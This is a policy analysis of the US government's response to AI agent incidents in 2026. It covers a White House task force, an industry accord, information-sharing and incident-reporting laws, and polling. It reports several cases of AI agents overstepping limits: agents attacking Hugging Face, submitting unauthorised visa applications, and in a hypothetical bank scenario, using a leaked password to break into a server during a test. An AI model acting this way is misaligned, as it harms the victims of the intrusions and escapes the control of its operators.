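The administration's own demands have changed a great deal since the 2025 order, when it saw state AI laws as an obstacle to the industry. Ten months later, its task force told companies to disclose "incidents involving their models" immediately, whether or not anyone was injured. As written, that duty is much broader than California's. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, since a government can want a single national rule that is also strict. But the October demand suggests that the administration is not worried only about burdening AI companies.

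### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

Three weeks after the November meeting, the task force's leaders met the six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to dates for carrying out their promises, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
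- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

None of the dates concerns incident reporting. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan noted that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

The White House described the problem more directly than it had in November. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it called for controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording closely follows the accord's clause on unintended hacking. The officials and companies were calmer about another danger, repeating the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

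The new monitoring teams could help companies notice what their models have done, but they would not make companies disclose it. Michael's reporting standards might require disclosure, but the 3 December timetable included no date for them.

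## Reporting by banks, utilities and emergency services

The other topic on 12 November was how to get organisations to report attacks against them. Two federal laws already deal with this. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expires on 11 December 2026, protects organisations that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. A 2022 law will require many of them to report serious incidents, but the government has not finished the rules needed to bring that requirement into force.

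Federal officials have long wanted banks to report break-ins. Barack Obama signed the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, Joe Biden signed the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, and Trump's own cyber officials want Congress to renew the 2015 law. The task force could pursue the same goal without anyone changing their mind about an AI takeover.

### Why an attacked firm may keep quiet

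Suppose a water company finds an intruder in its billing system, shuts it out and sees no damage. If the company tells anyone, its customers' lawyers may learn when the break-in happened, and perhaps that the company had put off fixing the flaw that let the intruder in. A regulator might also open an investigation.

A listed company must also decide whether a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors. If it decides so, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives it four business days from that decision to disclose the incident. A company will struggle to tell investors that an incident was minor if it has already described it to an agency as serious.

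Banks probably have the most to fear from bad publicity, since worried depositors can move their money in minutes. A county's 911 centre has no depositors or shareholders, but journalists can request its records, and an account of how someone got into the dispatch system would help other attackers.

A report mostly benefits others. If a water company has already shut an intruder out, its report mainly helps the next water company that is targeted. Even a well-run firm could therefore conclude that it is better off not reporting.

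There is some evidence that this happens with AI. On 20 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity. Experts told the GAO that uncertainty over liability was a key reason firms were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

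Firms also complain about paperwork. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reported that representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors had told the GAO about conflicting and redundant rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Liability protection does not reduce this paperwork, so a firm that faces no legal risk may still delay reporting.

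### What the 2015 law allows and protects

The law's initials, CISA, are also those of the cybersecurity agency, and the two have been confused even in the Senate. The law does not oblige anyone to share anything. It gives organisations permission to do three things:

- **Monitor.** A firm may watch the traffic on its own systems, and on someone else's with written consent. Constantin noted that the law shields this monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules.
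- **Defend.** It may block or trap an intruder on those systems, but it may not break into or damage anyone else's computers in return.
- **Share.** It may exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with other firms, with state and local bodies and with the federal government. An indicator is information that helps someone recognise a threat, such as the internet address an attacker used or the flaw it got in through.

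Before sharing, the firm has to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If it follows these rules, it gets several protections, each of which has a limit. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and the think tank CNAS (2026) have summarised these protections.

| What the firm fears | What the law does | What the firm still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Bars suits over the monitoring or sharing itself | Customers can sue over the break-in |
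| Regulators | Stops them using the shared information against the firm | They can act on the same facts if they learn them another way |
| Publicity | Exempts shared information from public-records requests | Separate duties to tell customers and investors |
| Competition law | Lets rivals exchange threat information | Price-fixing and similar deals remain illegal |

The law protects a firm from liability for reporting a failure, but not for the failure itself. A bank that warns other banks about a flaw can still lose a lawsuit for knowingly leaving that flaw unfixed for a year.

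Taken literally, the task force's idea of reporting without fear of legal consequences goes much further than the 2015 law. Only Congress could provide such broad protection, because the White House cannot stop a customer from suing a bank. The White House could ask federal regulators to be lenient with firms that report.

Under a broader shield, the customers whose data the intruder took would lose their claim to compensation, and the bank would lose one of its reasons to fix flaws promptly. American aviation rules offer a reasonable compromise. Pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system can avoid penalties, unless they caused an accident or broke the rules deliberately. A similar arrangement for banks could protect reports of near misses and leave customers free to sue over real losses.

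The 2015 law also limits its protection from lawsuits to "private entities", a term that includes city-owned power, gas and water utilities but not a county's 911 centre. The centre would have to rely on whatever immunity its state gives to public bodies. Emergency services were one of the sectors the task force wanted to hear from.

CNAS notes that the law gives stronger protection to information firms send through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels, which the cybersecurity agency runs. A firm can also discuss a threat with its own regulator without losing that protection. The president may set up another protected channel at a different agency, but not at the Department of Defense, where Emil Michael works. A company that sent threat data straight to Michael's office would probably have weaker protection than one that sent it to the cybersecurity agency. This could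 complicate his early-warning system, since AI developers are "private entities" too.

### Whether it covers AI agents

The GAO's experts said AI-specific threats are hard to report under the law because it predates generative AI. That is true of some threats but probably not of a break-in by an AI agent. The law defines a cybersecurity threat by what an action might do to a computer system and does not require a human attacker. If an agent gets into a bank's server with a stolen password, the bank can share the same details as it would about a human intruder.

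Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, takes a similar view. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he would still like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers.

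Information about a model's tendencies is harder to classify as a threat indicator. For example, a developer might notice that its agents often look for stray passwords when they cannot finish a task. This may not count as a threat indicator because no attack has occurred yet, but a bank would want to know about it.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress originally gave the law ten years. Since those ran out, it has kept the law going with short extensions:

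- 1 October to 12 November 2025: lapsed
- Until 30 January 2026: first extension
- 31 January to 3 February 2026: lapsed
- Until 30 September 2026: second extension
- Until 11 December 2026: third extension, in a stopgap funding act of 2 September.

In July the House passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups wrote to the bill's negotiators on 1 November, asking them to keep the extension. The groups argued that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders depend on sharing information quickly. Banks and utilities were among the industries behind the request, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senior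 Trump officials have also asked for a straightforward renewal.

The Senate's version of the defence bill contains no extension. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment that, he told Roll Call, would make it illegal for federal officials to press social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has called Paul "the impediment" and accused him of confusing the law with the agency.

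Paul's complaint is about the agency, which worked on online disinformation under Biden. Starks reported that this work has ended, so the amendment would mainly restrain a future administration. Someone who shares Paul's concern could answer that a bill everybody wants is the best place to put such a rule. But banks and water companies had no part in that dispute, and the delay harms them.

On 23 November, 18 days before the deadline, Bureaucracy Times still described a standoff. In October, Roll Call had reported little sign that it would end before the new Congress meets in January. The committee may have a different chair by then. Another short extension would keep the protections in place in the meantime, as three have already.

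### What stops if the law lapses

If Congress does nothing, firms can still share information after 11 December, but whatever they share from then on will lack the law's protections, and someone will have to decide whether each exchange is worth the risk. After the 2025 lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to check immediately whether they could continue sharing. Constantin wrote that without the law "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds".

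A veto of that kind delays warnings. An agent can do in an hour what might take a person days, so a warning held until Monday for a lawyer to approve may arrive after the next break-in.

According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*, Congress made the early-2026 renewal of CISA 2015 retroactive to 30 September 2025. Firms that kept sharing information during the 2025 lapse were lucky, because they could not have known this would happen when they took the risk, and Congress might not do it again.

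It is unclear how much damage the lapses have done. In August 2025, *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (Daniel, 2025) warned that failure to renew the law would be a considerable blow to cybersecurity. Fourteen months later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. The law may still be needed, because it has been out of force for less than seven weeks in total, and companies that already exchange threat data have contracts and habits that can survive a short gap.

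Daniel suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged new organisations from joining. If he is right, those discouraged are the ones the task force most needs to reach, such as small utilities, community banks and AI developers that have rarely shared such information.

### The mandatory law that is not yet in force

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which makes reporting mandatory rather than voluntary. A firm must report a serious cyber incident to the cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

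Those duties begin only when the agency's final rule takes effect. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) describes the agency's 2024 proposal. The rule would apply to organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they are too big to count as small businesses, and to some others, such as certain hospitals, whatever their size. Frank Balonis, an executive at the security company Kiteworks, put the number of organisations covered at about 316,000. They would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. The agency could subpoena those that failed to report an incident, and the government could take them to court.

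The 2022 law protects firms much as the 2015 law does. The public cannot obtain a report through a records request, and officials cannot use it as evidence in an enforcement action. But Balonis cautioned that the protection does not cover the underlying incident, so a bank that reports on time can still face questions about how the intruder got in.

A large AI developer might fall under the proposed rule as an information technology company. It would then have to report attacks on its own systems, but not attacks that its agents make on others. For example, OpenAI might have had to report in July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, but Hugging Face would have been responsible for reporting the break-in at Hugging Face.

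The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then targets of May and September 2026. On 1 October it sent the rule to the White House's budget office for review. That office has often cleared rules within a few weeks, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but it was still reviewing this one in late November. The text is not public, so firms do not know how far the agency has met their requests for a narrower and less burdensome rule. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

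When the task force met on 12 November, a rule that would require many critical industries to report had been under review at the White House for six weeks. The administration can finish the rule itself, whereas the future of the 2015 law depends on Congress. The administration may have good reasons to take its time, since a badly drafted rule for 316,000 organisations would overwhelm the agency with reports. But if the review continues and Congress does nothing, from 12 December the country will have neither the legal protection for voluntary sharing nor the general duty to report.

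### A hypothetical break-in at a regional bank

Imagine a publicly traded regional bank. On Monday 7 December its security staff notice that someone has used a contractor's password to log in to a file server and copy 300 loan files, including customers' names and account numbers. They shut the intruder out by noon but do not know who it was.

A week later, on 14 December, an AI company phones. One of its agents was taking a test that involved finding figures on small-business lending. It came across the contractor's password in some public code and used it without being told to.

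On 8 December, the bank can warn others before it knows any of this. It may share the internet addresses the intruder used, the pattern of its commands and the fact that the contractor's password had leaked. It must first remove the customers' names, since nobody needs them to spot the intruder. Banks often exchange such warnings through an industry body, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Its members compete with one another, so the protection from competition law is useful.

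The bank's position that week would look roughly like this.

| Who receives the information | Must the bank tell them? | Deadline | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other banks | No | None | The 2015 law, until 11 December |
| The cybersecurity agency | Not until the 2022 law's rule takes effect | 72 hours under that rule | The 2015 law, until 11 December; a separate disclosure shield |
| Its banking regulator | Yes, because the files contain sensitive customer data | As soon as possible; 36 hours at most if the incident seriously disrupts the bank | The regulator keeps it confidential but can act on it |
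| Investors | Only if the incident is material | Four business days after the bank decides that it is | None |
| Customers | Probably, under state laws and federal banking guidance | Varies by state | None |
| The AI company | No | None | The 2015 law, until 11 December |

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program can separately keep a voluntary report from public disclosure. It comes from a 2002 law that does not expire in December, so if the 2015 law lapses, the bank can still tell the agency about the break-in without worrying that a journalist will get the report.

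The phone call on 14 December changes little about what the bank must report, because most of these duties depend on the damage, not on who caused it. Even if the AI company says the break-in was a test, the 2022 law's exemption for good-faith testing would not apply, because it covers only tests requested by the system's owner, and this bank had not requested one.

The bank can usefully share more in this case. It can tell other banks which company's agents to look for, and compare logs with the company to establish what the agent took. The 2015 law protects both exchanges if it is still in force. If Congress let it lapse three days earlier, the bank's lawyers may want a signed agreement before the bank shares any logs, while copies of the loan files remain on the AI company's servers.

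The bank is also lucky that the AI company called, since the state AI laws would not have required the call. Neither the 2015 law nor the 2022 law would protect the AI company if the bank sued it over the break-in.

### Whether the forms would record a rogue agent

On 9 November, three days before the task force met, the cybersecurity agency released a new form for reporting incidents. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. The form also describes the intruder's behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents, but the cybersecurity agency invites everyone else to do so.

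The imaginary bank would probably choose "hacking techniques". The catalogue has an entry for logging in with a valid password, so the form would accurately record how the agent got in. But the categories describe methods, and a thief could have used the same one. An official counting the completed forms could not tell thieves from stray agents unless the bank had explained the difference elsewhere in its report.

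The bank could not have explained the attack on 8 December anyway, just as Hugging Face could not at first in July. The 2022 law partly addresses this by requiring firms to update a report when they learn something substantial, so the bank could add the AI company's name after the phone call. A question about whether the agent's operator intended the attack would provide most of the remaining information. It is unclear whether the agency will use the November form for mandatory reports.

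Officials might also learn of the attack from the AI company, through Michael's system. The Department of Homeland Security would then have the victim's report and the Pentagon would have the AI company's, and somebody would have to notice that both described the same event.

### The agency missing from the task force

The cybersecurity agency is the obvious body to match those reports, but it has no seat on the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that Trump told the group to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, and that experts said it could struggle to do that without the agency.

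The bank example gives some support to their concern. The agency runs the channel with the strongest legal protection, publishes the reporting form and will enforce the 2022 law. It is also the official national coordinator for the security of these sectors. A power company that has dealt with the agency for years knows whom to call there, but it may hesitate to give a list of its weak points to Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

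However, the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that key experts in AI security were among those who left. Daniel has noticed that the agency sends out fewer alerts. In May, sources told Axios that it already had only a secondary role in the response to AI models that can hack (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). One industry source added that its staff no longer seemed free to work with companies as they once had.

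These losses are a weak reason to leave the agency out, though they might explain why the White House did. The administration caused many of them, and the agency's legal duties have not moved to anyone else. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted in June that it was ready for a leading role in carrying out Trump's AI security order. Trump has since nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to run the agency.

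The task force can still work with the agency without making it a member. EconoTimes reported that one of the task force's three subcommittees is for coordination with private infrastructure operators. Cairncross, who helps lead another part of the task force's work, has spoken publicly about the 2022 law's rule. This arrangement may work well enough, but a small utility deciding whether to report a break-in needs to know whom to tell, and in November there were at least two plausible answers.

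### Cilluffo and Sellers's proposals

Auburn University's McCrary Institute studies threats to critical infrastructure. Four days after Trump announced his "AI Force", the institute's Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers published *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026). The plan proposed an "AI Assurance Compact" between AI developers, the government and the operators of essential services.

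The plan would be much stricter for developers than the company accord that followed a week later. Cilluffo and Sellers wanted independent evaluators inside frontier developers, with access like an employee's and freedom to publish safety findings. Developers would have to show that a dangerous system was safe enough before going ahead, and officials could order a temporary halt if a developer could not. The accord includes no such power. This part of the plan is unlikely to appeal to the White House, because the task force has been instructed to prevent overregulation.

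Their proposal on reporting is more modest and would close the biggest gap in the bank example. Developers would have to preserve the evidence of serious incidents and report them rapidly to the government and to the organisations affected, in this case the bank. They also propose that AI providers warn one another and likely victims, so that an attacker banned by one provider cannot simply move to another. The 2015 law already allows much of this sharing, as long as Congress keeps it in force.

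Cilluffo and Sellers thought clear objectives and authority mattered more than whether an AI czar, the AI Force or existing agencies took charge. That was a sensible response to a group that did not yet have a charter, but the choice of office matters for reporting because a firm's legal protection partly depends on who receives its information.

Their plan also covers failures that the two reporting laws handle badly. Many utilities already use AI to warn staff of equipment problems. Cilluffo and Sellers worry about the next step, when a utility lets an agent change settings or take equipment offline. Such an agent could exceed its authority without an outsider's involvement. If it shut down a pump that it had permission to control, the outage might not count as a cyber incident under either law, because there had been no intrusion. Before a utility deploys an agent, Cilluffo and Sellers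 want the operator to have evidence that it is safe for that task in that plant, and a way to keep essential services running when staff have to disconnect it.

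## Pressure from Congress, voters and the midterm elections

The White House had other reasons besides the attacks by AI agents to pay attention to AI in autumn 2026. Critics in both parties thought Trump was too close to the AI companies, and most voters wanted stricter rules. On 3 November his party lost control of Congress after a campaign in which data centres came up repeatedly. Fear of losing might explain the task force's work on incident reporting, which began before the vote and so could not have been a response to the result.

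### Criticism from both parties in August

Two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) quoted both Democrats and Trump supporters criticising the administration's ties to tech companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience, said there was "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and officials in the White House and the national security agencies. Bannon usually wants fewer regulators, but he called for "at least a rudimentary framework" for AI. Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House".

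Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said Trump had been "AWOL" because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said Trump "took millions from AI billionaires". He also mocked the June order's voluntary testing scheme, whose details the administration had not yet released.

Technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with him. In 2025 Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the company accord, and his wife Anna gave the committee $25 million.

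But donations explain the events of August better than those of October. If they had persuaded the government to leave the companies alone, the task force's leaders probably wouldn't have threatened "all SI companies" two months later. A critic could answer that the leaders were responding to Anthropic, which had little support in the administration. It had fallen out with the government earlier in the year by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

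The White House did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. It had earlier said it was monitoring the situation, and Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. Five weeks later he published the "hoax" posts, so the criticism had not softened his public statements.

### What voters told pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this.

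Other pollsters found wider gaps between the parties. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll from the two days after the "hoax" posts. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports a *New York Times* and Siena College survey on data centres. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for *The Economist*. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos questioned registered voters just after the accord, and International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) and the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) reported the results.

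| Poll | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% |
| *New York Times*/Siena, published mid-September | 1,503 likely voters | Oppose building data centres to power AI | 61% | 75% | 47% |
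| YouGov, 18–21 September | Included 1,401 registered voters | AI's risks are "very serious" | Not given | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Support stricter government regulation of AI | Not given | 80% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Support limits on building data centres | 56% | 69% | 43% |

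AI was a weak spot for Trump among his own voters. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his "handling of AI policy". Most of the other 60% were unsure, so he still had a chance to win them over.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published the day after the accord was signed, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, whom Trump had just asked to police themselves. In the same poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Because the question mentioned a drawback, the result is stronger evidence of support than a question about regulation alone would give. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and a third of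 Republicans agreed. By November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

Democrats had little advantage over Republicans on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

People can also hold an opinion about AI without basing their vote on it. When Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults in August what the country's most important problem was, 22% chose the economy, unemployment and jobs. AI was not on the list, and only 7% chose "other", though someone afraid of losing a job to AI may well have chosen the economy. Yam News reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, said AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't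 be.

### Did anyone poll the hoax claim?

None of the published results shows whether people agreed with Trump that an AI takeover is a hoax. On 15 September, the day after the posts, YouGov (2026) asked whether people approved of "the way Donald Trump is handling artificial intelligence", but a Trump supporter could approve and still worry about a takeover.

Several pollsters came closer by asking about the danger itself:

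- Quinnipiac found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.
- Reuters/Ipsos found 62% of registered voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.
- About two-thirds of respondents in a third poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

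Most Americans probably did not share Trump's certainty, but the polls do not show that most expected a takeover. People can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is very unlikely, such as a house fire.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Trump's September boast about stopping "people" suggests that he, too, feared humans more. These worries overlap, since most Americans in the CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

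### Data centres in the midterm campaign

When candidates talked about AI, they talked mainly about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run the models. Voters blamed the centres for rising electricity bills and, in dry places, for using up water. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these by more than three to one, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

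Democrats won both the House and the Senate. They also took governorships from Republicans in at least five states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it counted supported stronger rules or restrictions on them. Twelve of the candidates supported a ban or a moratorium.

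Well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat a Republican senator who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. Andrews's advertisements had called the senator "Data Center Darline".

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) went further and linked support for AI to defeat. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were boosters. That count means little without the share of boosters among the House Republicans who kept their seats. Incumbents usually lose in competitive districts in a bad year for their party, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. In the August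 Ipsos poll, only 37% of registered voters approved of Trump's work as president.

The Associated Press judged that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, though Democrats included them in their main argument about the cost of living. The election therefore put far more pressure on Trump over electricity bills than over rogue agents, and a rule making OpenAI report a break-in would not lower those bills.

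### Republicans on both sides

On 19 September Trump tried to make AI a partisan issue. In the post that promised an "AI Force", he also called the campaign against AI another hoax by the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and said it had begun with an attack on data centres, Stan reported. This second hoax claim was about his political opponents rather than machines taking over.

Stan checked Trump's claim against the Siena survey and concluded that Democrats had not invented the issue, because 47% of Republicans also opposed the data centres. Trump was right that Democrats were campaigning on it, since they paid for most of the advertising.

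Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data-centre companies had dug their own grave, which Stan called an unusually direct break with a president of his own party. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor pressed his Democratic opponent, David Crowley, to take a harder line on data centres. Crowley came to support a moratorium before winning.

Abbott objected to the data centres themselves, and Bannon to the lack of rules for the AI models inside them. Only Bannon's demand resembles the task force's later work, and he holds no office. Vance and Johnson, who both hold office, backed Trump's September posts, and the Republican Congress declined to pass restrictions on AI. Still, Newsweek scored the average Republican and Democratic lawmaker close together on AI safety and regulation, though far apart on data centres. A modest reporting rule might win more Republican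 votes than Trump's posts suggest.

### The bills Democrats planned

Within days of the election, Democrats were describing what they would do when they took over in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, set out the main plans:

- Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, wanted to protect consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centres.
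- Lori Trahan, a House member from Massachusetts, planned one bill to have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, and another to clarify that companies can be held responsible when AI systems act harmfully.
- Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies.

None of these requires anyone to report incidents. Trahan's liability bill would matter most to victims of rogue agents, such as a bank that an AI company's agent has broken into, because it could make it easier for them to sue. The bill need not conflict with the task force's idea of shielding critical industries that report attacks, because it targets the developer.

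Trump could veto any AI bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the administration. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, said Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James. Trump may be more reluctant to veto AI rules if they are part of a bill that funds the armed forces.

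Mills thought a crisis could also build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. That gives the White House a reason to want early warning of incidents, even if it wants no new law.

In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking about their security practices and any case in which their AI had done something its designers did not intend. The task force's leaders demanded much the same information that month. From January, Democrats will control committees that can compel executives to testify without a new law, which the task force cannot do. Casar has already called for AI executives to appear under oath. If Emil Michael's voluntary reporting system collects little, lawmakers could use a hearing to find out what the companies left out.

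### Before and after the vote

| Step | Date | Distance from the election | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump announces the "AI Force" | 19 September | 45 days before | A week of polls on AI and data centres |
| Trump and six companies sign the accord | 29 September | 35 days before | News of agents targeting government websites |
| Task force leaders demand disclosure | 9 October | 25 days before | Anthropic's report to the State Department; two critical polls |
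| Michael takes on the early-warning system | 15 October | 19 days before | The task force adopts its charter |
| The task force discusses reporting | 12 November | 9 days after | Democrats win Congress |
| Companies accept dates for audits | 3 December | 30 days after | Democrats prepare their bills |

The first four steps came before the election, but they could still be a response to expected losses. In an August Ipsos poll, registered voters preferred the Democratic candidate for Congress by 41% to 35%, so the White House had good reason to expect losses. Trump's attack on Democrats in the "AI Force" post also suggests that he was thinking about the campaign.

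But incident reporting was a strange way to win votes. Trump had already answered the complaint about electricity in July, when he unveiled a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" to shield households from the costs of the AI boom, according to a photo caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. The leaders made their demand of 9 October in reply to Anthropic's report on its model's visa applications, not to the two unflattering polls that had appeared that week.

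The task force's work continued after the 3 November election, but this is only limited evidence that it was more than a campaign gesture, because the defeat gave the White House and the companies a new motive to continue. An auditor that a company hires is easier to accept than the independent experts in Trahan's bill, and the December timetable lets the White House and the companies argue that Congress does not need to act. Trump's tone did not change after the defeat. Three days after the election, he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

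## How commentators explain the change

Commentators disagree about whether there was a change. Chelsie Napiza, who wrote the IBTimes UK article, presented the task force's work as a sign that the "hoax" claim had backfired. Zachary Basu of Axios thought Trump was behaving as he always had. Three other explanations fit parts of the record, though no named commentator appears to have argued them in full.

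| Explanation | Who gives it | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Events disproved the "hoax" claim | Napiza | New attacks after 14 September, then a change in what Trump said |
| Trump never changed | Basu | Trump keeps praising AI and attacking its critics |
| Takeover and hacking are different risks | Possible reading | Trump dismisses takeover but takes hacking seriously |
| Officials continued earlier work | Possible reading | The task force's plans grow out of those of June and July |
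| The accord and task force stand in for regulation | Possible reading | Plenty of activity but no binding rules |

### What Trump said in October and November

Trump's later remarks are the best check on these explanations. At first he repeated himself, again promising on 21 September that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

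On 9 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* that Trump had called people who still used the term "the enemy". On the same day, while his officials were investigating unauthorised visa applications, the leaders of his task force told companies to disclose every incident involving their models.

Days after his party lost Congress, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that "only foolish leadership" would turn down the riches it brings. Porter (2026) quoted the post in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*. Trump was urging states to welcome the industry, so the post is weak evidence of what he thought of the dangers.

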